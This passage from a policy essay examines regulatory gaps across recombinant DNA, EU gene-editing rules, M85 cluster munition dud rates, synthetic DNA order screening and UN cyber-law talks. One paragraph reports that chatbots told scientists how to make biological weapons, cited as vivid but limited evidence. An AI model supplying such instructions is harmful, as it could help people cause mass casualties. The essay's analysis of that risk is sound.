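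Nearly fifty years of work with recombinant K-12 have produced no known epidemic, so the scientists' second opinion was better than their first on the main question of fact. That record is a much weaker guide to other organisms, or to whether companies should screen orders for synthetic DNA, because the reassuring evidence was mostly about one weakened strain.

### Product or process

In the 1980s the dispute shifted from laboratory work to outdoor tests of engineered bacteria and crops, which companies and universities wanted to run. The evidence on K-12 was of little use in judging these tests. In 1984 an American court temporarily blocked a field trial of bacteria meant to protect plants from frost. NIH had approved the trial, but it had not designed its guidelines as a licensing system for agriculture.

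The White House responded in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, based on the premise that risk depends on a product's characteristics and use, regardless of how it was made. The FDA would review a drug made with engineered bacteria like any other drug. The EPA would regulate microbial pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture would regulate organisms that might harm plants. On this view, existing laws were largely sufficient, and Congress did not need to pass one specifically for gene technology.

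The agencies still wrote new regulations, and these again took the method of production into account. From 1987 the Department of Agriculture regulated engineered plants if their makers had used DNA from a plant pest. Many had, because a soil bacterium that counted as a pest was a convenient way to carry genes into plants. A developer who used another method could avoid review. In 2011 the department decided that it had no authority over a herbicide-tolerant grass whose developer had inserted the genes with a gene gun. In 2016 it reached the same decision about a mushroom edited to resist browning. The presence of pest DNA was a poor guide to the risks of the product itself, such as whether a plant might become a weed.

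The European Community chose a process-based system. One 1990 directive covered laboratory work with genetically modified microorganisms, and another covered the release of genetically modified organisms (GMOs) into the environment. The release directive defined a GMO as an organism whose genes had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Anything that met the definition needed an assessment and official consent before release, whatever its traits.

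One argument for starting with the process is that regulators must decide which organisms to examine before they know which are dangerous, and a new method is at least a sign that people have little experience with it. The weakness is that identical plants can face different rules because they were made differently. Each approach also needs some of the other. American regulators who look only at the product must still decide which new crops to examine, and European regulators who start with the method must still assess the traits.

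Americans and Europeans had access to much the same experiments, so something else probably explains why they differed. The United States already had national agencies with broad powers over drugs, pesticides and plant pests. The European Community had no equivalent, while Denmark had passed a gene-technology law in 1986 and Germany was preparing one. Without common legislation, a crop legal in one member state might have been banned in a neighbouring one. Even Europeans who worried little about the hazard therefore had a reason to want new rules.

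American and European policymakers also placed the burden of proof differently. American officials took years of harmless laboratory work as evidence that the technique carried no special danger, and they asked critics to identify one. European lawmakers treated the lack of experience with releases as a reason to examine each one beforehand. More data on K-12 would not have settled this disagreement. A long series of field trials with different organisms might have, but someone first had to decide what rules the trials would follow.

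### Gene-edited plants in the EU

Gene editing made the European definition hard to apply. Older genetic engineering usually added a gene from another species, but editing tools such as CRISPR, first described in 2012, can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA. Breeders had long produced similar changes by treating seeds with radiation or chemicals and keeping the useful mutants. The EU's 2001 directive, which replaced the 1990 one on releases, exempted mutagenesis (the deliberate production of mutations) but did not specify whether the exemption covered techniques invented later.

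The Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, brought a case over whether the exemption covered gene-edited plants. In July 2018 the Court of Justice of the EU held that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record, so gene-edited plants were GMOs and subject to the full requirements. The ruling removed the uncertainty about coverage, but many plant scientists saw a remaining purpose gap, because a plant with one precise edit needed an authorisation while a plant with many random mutations from radiation did not.

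National governments asked the Commission to study the matter, and in April 2021 it reported strong indications that the law was "not fit for purpose" for some of these techniques. It gave two main reasons. The EU's food safety authority had found no new hazards from simple edits compared with conventional breeding, so requiring a full assessment for all of them looked disproportionate. Officials also had trouble enforcing the law, because a laboratory can find a small mutation in imported grain but often cannot tell whether a scientist made it or it arose by chance. Looser rules would close this institutional gap by dropping a duty that inspectors could not check.

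After the ruling, only legislation could loosen the law. The European Commission proposed a regulation in July 2023, and the Parliament and the national governments adopted it on 17 June 2026. Six governments had voted against the text and three had abstained, according to the Council of the EU. In a release reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, Parliament presented the change as a shift towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up.

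The regulation creates two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding, and they are exempt from the GMO rules once officials have verified this. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. At Parliament's request, a plant engineered to tolerate herbicide or to produce insecticide cannot enter category 1, even if its edit is tiny. This exclusion is based on the plant's trait, but it doesn't apply to a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance, so the rules still depend on how a plant was made.

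AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) called this outcome a long-sought model for the seed companies Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva. Their commercial interest does not make the scientific case wrong, just as Boyer's company did not make K-12 dangerous. Critics also have concerns other than safety. Organic farmers want to keep edited plants out of their fields, and some shoppers want to avoid them even if they are harmless. The consumer group SAFE (2026) objects that the regulation removes labelling and traceability safeguards for category 1 plants.

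The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old GMO rules govern edited plants until then. According to the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, detailed rules on how a breeder proves that a plant belongs in category 1 are scheduled for early 2028. Much of the regulation's practical effect will depend on these rules, because a breeder who cannot predict a plant's category has little reason to invest. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the reform does not open a similar route for farm animals or microorganisms. It therefore leaves out bacteria, the organisms scientists had studied most closely in the 1970s.

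GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reported in September that Slovakia is asking the Court of Justice to strike down the regulation, and that a German organic plant-breeding association and others have brought a separate case in the EU's General Court. According to SAFE, Slovakia relies on the 2018 ruling that edited plants are GMOs. That ruling alone is a weak argument, because the Court was interpreting a directive that lawmakers are free to change. Slovakia would have a better case if it could show that the new regulation violates a higher-ranking rule, such as the precautionary principle in the EU treaties. Its prime minister, Robert Fico, came closer to that principle when he objected, in *PM Fico* by the Slovak news agency TASR, that nobody had evidence for the assurance that the plants were safe.

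## Demonstrations and field data: synthetic DNA and cluster munitions

The biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 had no accident to point to. People who want new rules usually try to show officials physical evidence, such as an unexploded bomblet in an olive grove or a piece of virus DNA that arrived by post. This evidence often persuades, but some of it would be just as persuasive if existing rules were adequate.

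### What an example can prove

A concrete example can prove that something is possible. In 2002 American scientists made infectious poliovirus from chemicals, and after that nobody could assume that locking away samples of a virus would keep it from people who would misuse it. An example can also show that a particular rule does not cover some conduct, as the case against the Prestel hackers did for British forgery law. It can reveal why a safeguard fails, which helps officials judge whether it will fail again, and it can make a risk vivid.

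How distressing a harm looks is not evidence that the law has a gap. A photograph of a child injured by a bomblet is equally distressing whether the soldiers who fired it obeyed the law or broke it. Proof that something is possible is evidence of a gap, but weak evidence on its own, because the law may already forbid it, as it does burglary.

In April 2026 The New York Times reported that chatbots had told scientists how to make biological weapons, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). A transcript of such an exchange is vivid evidence that a model will produce the instructions, but it doesn't show whether they would help someone without a scientist's training, or whether existing law already covers the company that made the model.

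### The law of war and the 1 percent bomblet

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets. Duds, the bomblets that fail to explode, can kill people years later. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*, governments first proposed a ban in the 1970s, mainly in response to the weapons' use in Southeast Asia, but the effort failed.

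International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars may be fought, already forbade indiscriminate attacks. It also forbade attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, a test lawyers call proportionality. Britain, the United States and Russia were among the governments that thought these rules were enough if armies applied them properly. They could also argue that a 2003 protocol on clearing explosives after a war already covered duds.

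Anyone applying the proportionality test to a cluster munition needs to know how many duds it will leave. For Britain, the important figure was the failure rate of the M85, an Israeli-designed bomblet with a self-destruct device that was supposed to set it off if its main fuze failed. Its makers claimed that fewer than 1 percent became duds. According to *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), the British army fired 102,802 of the bomblets in Iraq in 2003, and its commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74 percent, which would have left about 760 duds. A bomb-disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four duds from each 49-bomblet shell, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in total, but nobody had kept systematic records.

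The war in Lebanon in summer 2006 gave investigators a better chance to check. Israel fired perhaps four million bomblets, most of them older American types without self-destruct devices. Clearance experts put the failure rate for many of the types used at about 25 percent, according to Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon*. Israel also used M85s, in smaller numbers. King and colleagues confirmed 19 places where M85s had landed, studied six of them in detail and found enough evidence at three to calculate a failure rate.

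| Source of the M85 figure | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers' claims | Under 1% |
| British assumption in Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Bomb-disposal expert's recollection, Iraq | About 4–8% |
| Head of UN clearance work in Lebanon | At least 6% on average |
| Three sites in Lebanon | At least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

The UN estimate comes from an interview with IPS, a news agency. The study does not establish an average dud rate for Lebanon because its three sites were not a random sample. Clearance teams had reported them because they contained duds, and King and colleagues acknowledged that a place where every M85 exploded would not have been on the list. At another site, a clearance group had estimated a dud rate of only 1.5 to 3 percent, though it recommended a more thorough search.

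The Lebanon data are still strong evidence against the British assumption. If each bomblet had failed independently at a rate of 0.74 percent, only about one shell in 30,000 would have left five or more duds, so selective reporting is a poor explanation for three sites with rates around 10 percent. King and colleagues also left out shells that had failed to open properly, which accounted for another 43 duds at one site. The conditions were favourable too, with mostly hard ground and gun crews under little pressure.

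The study also explained why the tests had been misleading. An M85 bomblet needs the shell's spin to arm itself, but too much spin can break its parts. Bomblets can also be crushed as they leave the shell or collide in the air. Such damage can disable both the main fuze and the self-destruct device, so the backup often failed along with the fuze. Tests on hard ground rarely revealed this, because the main fuze usually worked there. For the same reason, similar bomblets were also likely to do worse in combat than in tests.

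Some defenders of the M85 instead cited its "hazardous dud rate", which counted only armed duds. One source put that rate at 0.06 percent. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian group that clears mines, reported that when Norwegian researchers put unarmed duds in concrete mixers to imitate rough handling, about 24 percent of all the duds and 19.4 percent of the M85s exploded.

### Which premise the figures broke

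The Lebanon figures cast doubt on whether the proportionality rule in international humanitarian law (IHL), as armies were applying it, achieved its purpose. Everyone accepted that IHL applied to cluster munitions. But a commander who plans for a failure rate of 0.74 percent and gets 10 percent leaves more than thirteen times as many duds as expected. Because IHL judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them, one who trusted the official figure could comply with the law and still leave a village's fields unusable.

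Accurate failure rates would not solve the problem of the number of bomblets. They would answer the concern about the M85 figures, as a defender of existing law could fairly argue, since after 2007 no well-informed commander could have relied on 0.74 percent. But King and colleagues calculate that even at a 1 percent failure rate, the cluster munitions fired into Lebanon would have left about 40,000 duds. Commanders weigh proportionality attack by attack, so hundreds of attacks that each pass the test can together make a district dangerous for years. This purpose gap would remain even if every army had accurate figures.

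The M85 study weakened the case for a proposed compromise. Some governments were willing to ban older cluster munitions if the treaty exempted bomblets with self-destruct devices or a failure rate under 1 percent. King and colleagues argued that no existing test could show whether a bomblet would meet that limit in combat. Inspectors therefore could not have checked compliance with a 1 percent limit, which would have left the treaty with an institutional gap from the start.

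The war also raised the question of whether people were describing violations of existing law as a gap in the law. Human Rights Watch argued that many of Israel's cluster strikes were indiscriminate and so already illegal. If that is right, those strikes called for enforcement of existing law. (The same question arises about reported uses of autonomous weapons.) This objection mostly doesn't apply to the M85 findings, because they concern how the bomblet behaves regardless of who fires it or whether the attack is lawful.

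### How far Britain moved

Some governments changed their position before there was any data from Lebanon. Norway suspended its use of cluster munitions in May 2006 and Belgium banned them in June, according to a Human Rights Watch timeline. The war in Lebanon began in July and was a focusing event that brought many more governments into the debate. UN talks that November ended without an agreement to negotiate a ban, so Norway started separate negotiations, which opened in Oslo in February 2007.

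In March 2007 Britain withdrew its older cluster munitions but kept the M85, citing its claimed failure rate. Article 36's *Out of Balance*, a critique from before the treaty, accused British officials of having ignored the field data they had and repeated manufacturers' figures. King and colleagues published their study late in 2007, but Britain kept seeking an exemption into the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008. It agreed to give up all its cluster munitions only shortly before those talks ended. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United Kingdom*, this change significantly influenced other countries.

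The six-month delay makes it hard to credit the study alone with the decision. By May 2008 retired British commanders were calling for a ban, most of Britain's European allies were ready to sign, and Prime Minister Gordon Brown made the final decision himself. The field data probably mattered because they took away the Ministry of Defence's best argument for an exemption, which made the M85 easier to give up when political pressure grew.

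The negotiations made the data more useful by shifting the burden of proof from critics of the weapon, who had carried it under IHL, to governments. The draft treaty covered all cluster munitions, and governments that wanted an exemption had to justify it. The final text sets no maximum failure rate. It exempts only weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must weigh more than four kilograms, seek out a single target, and have electronic self-destruct and self-deactivation devices.

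Governments outside the treaty drew other conclusions from the same war. The United States adopted a maximum failure rate of 1 percent for its future cluster munitions in 2008, and in 2017 it abandoned the deadline for meeting that standard. Lithuania, which had joined the treaty, gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave. Norwegian People's Aid has since republished the M85 study, and its *Notice of Re-release* rejects the claim that any manufacturer can achieve a 1 percent failure rate in combat.

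### Test orders for synthetic DNA

Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, which use it for work such as developing vaccines and crops. Since the mid-2000s, many of these companies have voluntarily checked who is buying and compared orders with the genes of dangerous organisms. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the American system as a series of steps that companies and government took in reaction to events, beginning with the creation of a synthetic poliovirus in 2002. Supporters of voluntary screening argue that reputable companies make most of the world's synthetic DNA and have strong reasons not to supply terrorists.

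Journalists and researchers have tested this argument by placing orders. In 2006 a reporter for The Guardian bought a short, harmless piece of a smallpox gene, and the supplier sent it to a London flat without realising what it was. The purchase showed that such an order could get through and drew attention to the lack of any British law requiring suppliers to check. It did not show that anyone could make smallpox, and a single order from one company revealed little about the rest of the industry.

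A larger test in 2023 partly answered that last objection. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them filled the order. Because screening was voluntary, the results are evidence of a gap in what the rules covered rather than of suppliers breaking them.

Both tests were staged, which matters only if the testers had an advantage that a real attacker would lack. The suppliers did not know about the tests, so they screened the orders as if they were real. But the researchers in 2023 had expert knowledge and belonged to a respectable institution, and a supplier might reasonably say it had sold to a legitimate customer. The 2023 test is therefore better evidence of weaknesses in screening than of a terrorist's chance of success.

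A failed screen also doesn't show that the law should require screening, because a company using weak software would miss the same orders if a statute required that software. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could produce altered versions of known toxins that screening software often missed. They had already worked with the software's makers on a repair, which caught most of the altered versions without any new law.

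The better argument for compulsory screening is that competition undermines voluntary screening. Screening costs money and can delay orders, so a supplier that skips it can charge less. A buyer refused by one supplier can also look for a less careful one, and malicious buyers would seek out the suppliers least likely to screen voluntarily.

Many of the companies now want a law. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to the think tank FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The biologists of 1977, by contrast, had lobbied against legislation on their own work. The manufacturers' support is partly self-interested, since a company that already pays for screening benefits when its rivals must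 pay too.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists among the policy's risks regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, reply that a uniform standard would prevent capture. They also cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. Any such ratio depends heavily on a guess about how often someone would attempt an attack without screening.

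### Where compulsory screening stands

The United States has a binding rule only for federally funded buyers. A 2024 framework told recipients of federal research money to buy from suppliers that screened, and encouraged everyone else to do so. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test it with simulated attacks. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

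These provisions respond to the test orders more directly than a screening requirement alone would, because an outside body will check whether the screening works. But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, NIST's part depends on its budget, and a later president can change it. It also does not cover privately funded laboratories. Two bills in Congress would require suppliers to screen orders from all customers. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the first, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January, and members of the House of Representatives have introduced the other. Congress has passed neither, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative wants it to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

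Britain relies on non-binding guidance. DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, published in October 2024, sets out what the government expects of suppliers and buyers. According to The Star, ministers were considering legislation in August 2026, and one option was to amend existing laws to require screening.

The European Commission proposed a general duty in December 2025. Its Biotech Act would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, as White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* explains. The Commission argues, in the text circulated by the Council of the EU, that missing or conflicting national rules weaken prevention and put careful companies at a disadvantage. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), an advisory body, wants to go further and license the buyers of products of concern, much as governments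 control the ingredients of illegal drugs.

The Biotech Act is not yet law. EU ministers agreed on a position in June 2026, but Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) described that position as covering the accompanying directive. The screening duty is in the proposed regulation.

### What experiments show about officials

Political scientists and economists have tested how officials respond to different kinds of evidence, though mostly on subjects far from weapons or biotechnology. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues report two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, officials could pay to learn the results of studies. They valued larger studies more, and they changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. In the second, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence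 that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes, which made the mayors' municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. Statistics can change policy, at least when the policy is cheap and uncontroversial.

Officials are less careful about the quality of statistics. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville found that people paid too little attention to the uncertainty in a study's results and responded more to good news than to bad. For *Weighing the Evidence*, a related experiment at development-bank workshops, Vivalt, Coville and KC asked officials to choose between school programmes. Officials would accept a gain in enrolment 6.3 percentage points smaller if a local expert had recommended the programme. Local relevance evidently mattered a great deal to them, which may help explain why a familiar local example can outweigh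 a better study from elsewhere.

The most relevant experiment comparing stories with expertise concerns AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank that emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators. Some received a story about AI, others expert information, and others a more neutral message. The stories drew about as much engagement as the expert information. But the researchers measured engagement by behaviour such as clicking on links, which does not necessarily show that legislators changed their minds about the law.

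*When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (2020), a meta-analysis of 61 studies by Freling and colleagues, found that statistics usually persuaded the general public more than anecdotes did. Anecdotes had the advantage when people were emotionally involved, for instance because a threat was severe, as it is with weapons and engineered diseases. None of the experiments compared one striking demonstration with a finding replicated by several teams, so they cannot show how much more officials would learn from a second M85 study or a repeat of the DNA orders.

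More evidence does not always persuade people who have already taken a side. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues showed 954 Danish politicians figures comparing the performance of public and private services. Many misread figures that contradicted their views, and those views influenced their reading more when the researchers supplied more evidence. If British defence officials reasoned in the same way, evidence from a third or fourth contaminated site in Lebanon would have persuaded few of them, and campaigners had more to gain from persuading governments that had not yet taken a side.

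## The fear that new rules will weaken existing ones

Some experts accept the evidence of a gap in existing rules but still oppose a new rule, because they expect it to leave people with less protection than they have now. Diplomats have made this argument about cyber operations and nuclear weapons, and some make it in the talks on autonomous weapons.

### Four ways to lose protection

Suppose one country's military hackers shut down a hospital's computers in another country in peacetime. Existing law may well forbid this, because states must respect each other's sovereignty and stay out of each other's internal affairs, but governments disagree about what those duties require online. Someone therefore proposes a treaty that expressly protects hospital computers. The proposal could backfire in four ways.

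The attacking country could argue that if governments needed a treaty to forbid the attack, it was lawful before and still is for countries that don't join. This reverse implication, which lawyers call an *a contrario* argument, works only if the old rule is unclear, the new one looks like a change in the law, and whoever decides the matter treats that change as evidence of what the law used to be. International law is especially vulnerable to this argument because much of it is custom, meaning what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. A government that campaigns for a treaty by insisting that nothing protects hospitals supplies evidence against the old rule, even if it never gets the treaty.

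Opponents of the existing rule could also use the talks to weaken it. This danger is real if they have enough votes or a veto, and if today's governments would agree to a worse text than the existing one. A country can refuse to join a bad treaty, which limits the damage. In a legislature, the losing side has less protection because the majority binds everyone. Some defenders of American state AI laws fear a weak federal statute for this reason.

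A third risk is that a narrow list replaces a broad principle. If the treaty names hospitals, power stations and waterworks, hackers who wipe a blood bank's records can point out that the drafters left out blood banks. This is a good argument only if the list is meant to be complete and replaces the general duty to respect sovereignty. If that duty still applies, the list can only add to it.

Finally, the talks could last ten years, and the attacking country could say throughout that nobody can hold it responsible until the talks end. This delay does little harm unless governments would otherwise have spent those years enforcing or clarifying the old rule.

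### What drafters can do about it

The usual protection is a savings clause, which states that the new rule leaves existing obligations unchanged. It protects against reverse implication fairly well when the existing obligation is clear, but it doesn't resolve doubts about what the existing obligations are.

The best-known clause of this kind dates from an 1899 peace conference at The Hague, where governments were writing down the laws of war. Belgium and other small countries feared that written rules on military occupation would give invading armies new rights and leave civilians who resisted without protection. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed a declaration that principles drawn from custom, the laws of humanity and the public conscience would still protect people in cases the rules did not cover. Later treaties on the laws of war repeat this Martens clause. The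 clause makes it hard to argue that whatever a treaty omits is allowed, but lawyers still disagree over whether it can forbid anything that custom does not. It also applies only to armed conflict, so it would not help the hospital in peacetime.

Another approach is to write a document that explains existing law without claiming to change it, such as an expert report or a government's published legal position. Such documents are quicker to produce than treaties, though a hostile government can ignore them.

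A treaty can also restate the old law before adding to it. In the first article of the Genocide Convention of 1948, the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law, and later articles add duties to punish it and to pass national laws. Three years later, the International Court of Justice advised that the principles behind the convention bound even countries that had not joined. Restating the old law is the strongest protection against reverse implication, but the negotiators have to agree on what that law was, which is often what they are arguing about.

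### Cyber operations: the reports of 2013 and 2015

The UN General Assembly first took up the security of information and communications technology (ICT) in 1998. From 2004 it set up six successive groups of government experts, each of which could issue a report only if all its members agreed. In 2013 the third group agreed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to what states do online.

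The fourth group went further in 2015, with two compromises. *International Cyber Law Politicized*, a 2017 article on the website Just Security by two editors of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, describes both. Western governments wanted the report to mention the right of self-defence against a cyber attack and others refused, so the experts wrote that the Charter applies "in its entirety", which includes the article on self-defence. They also avoided naming IHL and noted only its principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, "where applicable".

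The 2015 group also listed eleven voluntary norms of good behaviour. If sparing another country's power grid is listed as voluntary, readers could infer that no binding rule requires it. Governments responded with a savings clause in the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), reaffirming that norms "do not replace or alter" their legal obligations.

Such a clause settles little when the obligation itself is in dispute, as one norm shows. Under it, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. This is close to the duty in the *Corfu Channel* case, which concerned mines in Albanian waters. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) records that France, Japan and others consider it a binding duty online as well, while Britain preferred to discuss it among the voluntary norms. The voluntary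 version may have made Britain's position easier to hold, but it probably did not create the disagreement, because governments had never settled how the old duty applied to computers.

### The breakdown of 2017

The fifth group collapsed on 23 June 2017 over three proposed additions to the list of applicable law: self-defence, IHL and a veiled reference to countermeasures. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as hacking back, that a state may use to make another state stop breaking the law. Cuba objected, and Russia and China reportedly did too.

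Cuba's representative, quoted in Just Security, argued that applying IHL to cyber operations would "legitimize a scenario of war". This argument resembles reverse implication, because Cuba inferred from rules on how to fight online that fighting online is acceptable. It is weak as a legal argument because IHL applies to both sides of any war, whoever started it, and a separate body of law governs whether a state may use force at all.

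Michele Markoff, the American expert, also worried about what people would infer from the report. In *Explanation of Position* (Markoff, 2017), she said that leaving out the lawful responses to a cyber attack would neither deter attackers nor show that international law limits those responses, and she refused to accept the draft. Her position shows that clarifying instruments can also suffer from the narrow-list problem. Once governments have openly argued over whether to mention self-defence, readers may take its omission to mean that it does not apply.

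Both sides had interests that matched their principles. The United States was better than most countries at tracing attacks, so it had more use for a right to respond. Cuba was much worse at it and feared that stronger countries would act on their own accusations. A possible explanation raised in the article is that some of the objectors may have wanted to deny Western countries a legal justification for answering attacks that the objectors themselves launched.

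The breakdown seems to have done little lasting damage to the law. In 2021 a sixth group of experts and a separate working group open to all UN members reaffirmed that international law applies. The experts named IHL for the first time and noted that it applies only in armed conflict. They also directly answered Cuba's objection by adding that recalling IHL's principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict.

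### The working group that ended in 2025

A second open working group met from 2021 to 2025 and again had to decide by consensus. Governments took roughly three positions.

| Position | Governments that took it | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate a binding treaty | Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Venezuela, with support from China | ICT has unique features that leave gaps in existing law |
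| Apply existing law | The United States, EU members, Australia, Japan, Israel | The law is technology-neutral, and any gaps are in how governments understand it |
| Clarify the law first and perhaps write a treaty later | Brazil, Egypt, the Philippines | The two approaches do not exclude each other |

Russia and five other governments submitted an outline for a treaty on "information security" in 2023. Russia uses that term to cover hostile content as well as hacking, so critics feared a treaty would help justify censorship. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thinks Russia and its partners resisted existing law to advance their treaty. If so, they had a reason to keep existing law looking inadequate.

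The governments that defended existing law were sometimes reluctant to say what it required. Vague law is convenient for a country with strong cyber forces, whether or not it favours a treaty. Israel told the group that there was "currently no need" for a new binding instrument, according to the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025). It also said that governments should reach a common understanding of existing law before writing new rules. Yet Dominioni and Persi Paoli record that Israel cautioned against using the group's reports to settle whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can break. Like Russia, it also resisted language on when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force.

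The fear that a partial list would weaken the rules left off it came up here too, although nobody was yet drafting a treaty. The group's reports mentioned only some parts of the UN Charter, and Britain, Canada, Brazil and others insisted that nobody should infer that the rest did not apply. They had some reason to worry, because Iran and Cuba expressed reservations about applying the whole Charter automatically.

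Talks about existing law were also easy to reopen. The final draft dropped a reference to a 2024 resolution on protecting civilians from cyber operations, which an international Red Cross conference had adopted by consensus. El Salvador regretted the removal of a sentence explaining when a cyber operation could count as a use of force. Digital Watch reported that many delegations at the last session were unhappy that references to international humanitarian law had disappeared while proposals for a treaty remained.

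How much the group lost is disputed. The human-rights organisation Global Partners Digital complains in *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) that the chair removed agreed language reaffirming that international law applies. But the fifth paragraph of the group's report still reaffirms this in almost the same words as before, so the basic commitment survived, although the legal section lost detail. A consensus report is also a poor guide to what the law is, because a single government can keep a sentence out.

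The best evidence that states can use treaty talks as an excuse comes from a session in March 2023. According to Global Partners Digital, Russia and Iran said explicitly that accountability for peacetime attacks, such as those on critical infrastructure, depended on a binding agreement. Under existing law, a state is responsible for any wrongful act that can be attributed to it, even without a special treaty. Nobody can show that the treaty talks made either country less restrained, but both were already using the lack of a treaty to deny responsibility.

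Fear of a treaty also helped to remove a proposed forum for clarifying existing law. An earlier draft had proposed a permanent UN group on international law in cyberspace. European governments and the United States, which said existing law only needed clarifying, worried that the group would become a place to pursue treaty proposals, and the next draft left it out. Egypt called the omission "very alarming", and Brazil and El Salvador also regretted it.

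### The Global Mechanism and national positions

The working group's successor, the Global Mechanism, is a permanent body with one specialised group on threats to critical infrastructure and another on helping countries build up their defences. It held its first full meeting from 20 to 24 July 2026, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Governments discussed international law for part of one day.

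Governments now do much of the clarifying outside these talks, by publishing their own readings of the law. By October 2026, 37 states had done so (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*). The 55 members of the African Union adopted a common position in January 2024, and the EU issued one later that year. These statements can strengthen customary law because they record what governments believe the law requires, and no other country can veto them. They can also expose disagreements that a vague joint report would hide.

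The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes IHL, has made a case for new rules without conceding that existing ones fail to protect civilians. It told the working group that existing law can protect civilians from cyber operations if governments interpret it properly, but that new rules will be needed to strengthen it if they read it as covering only physical damage. On this view, a new treaty would be a response to governments' bad interpretations, which makes it harder to cite as proof that the conduct used to be lawful.

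### The UN cybercrime convention

The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe adopted in 2001, requires its members to outlaw offences such as hacking and help each other collect electronic evidence. Russia never joined, partly because one article lets foreign investigators obtain some data without asking the government of the country where it is stored. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiating a global treaty that Russia had proposed. The United States and EU members voted against it, and many critics feared that the new treaty would undercut the Budapest Convention and weaken its human-rights safeguards.

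The General Assembly adopted the result, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. Its core offences closely follow the Budapest Convention, and it leaves out the extremism-related offences that Russia had wanted. A savings clause lets countries keep using their existing treaties with each other. Another clause states that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights. Iran tried to delete that clause near the end of the talks and lost by 102 votes to 23. Hostile amendment was therefore a real danger, and the governments that had opposed the treaty prevented much of it by staying to negotiate.

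Critics still have a serious complaint about the convention, which requires countries to share electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the crime involved no hacking. A government that punishes dissent that severely could ask other countries for evidence against dissidents. Those countries may refuse if they believe the government is pursuing someone for their political opinions, but they might not realize that it is.

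Governments have not abandoned the Budapest Convention so far. It had 64 members when the General Assembly voted in 2019 and about 80 by the end of 2025, though the growth may partly reflect its supporters' efforts to recruit members while governments were negotiating the rival UN convention. It will be easier to judge whether the new convention weakens the old one once it has been in force for some years and police forces can choose which treaty to use.

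Russia has already used the new treaty as an argument against existing law, though. According to the United Nations compendium, it told the working group in July 2025 that the negotiations had "vividly" shown that it was untenable to claim existing law is sufficient. The argument is poor, because the convention is about crimes that people commit and contains almost nothing on what one state may do to another. But Russia's use of it confirms part of what the critics feared. A government can vote against starting talks, join them to limit the damage, and then hear others cite the result as proof that it was wrong about existing law.

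### Nuclear weapons before the World Court

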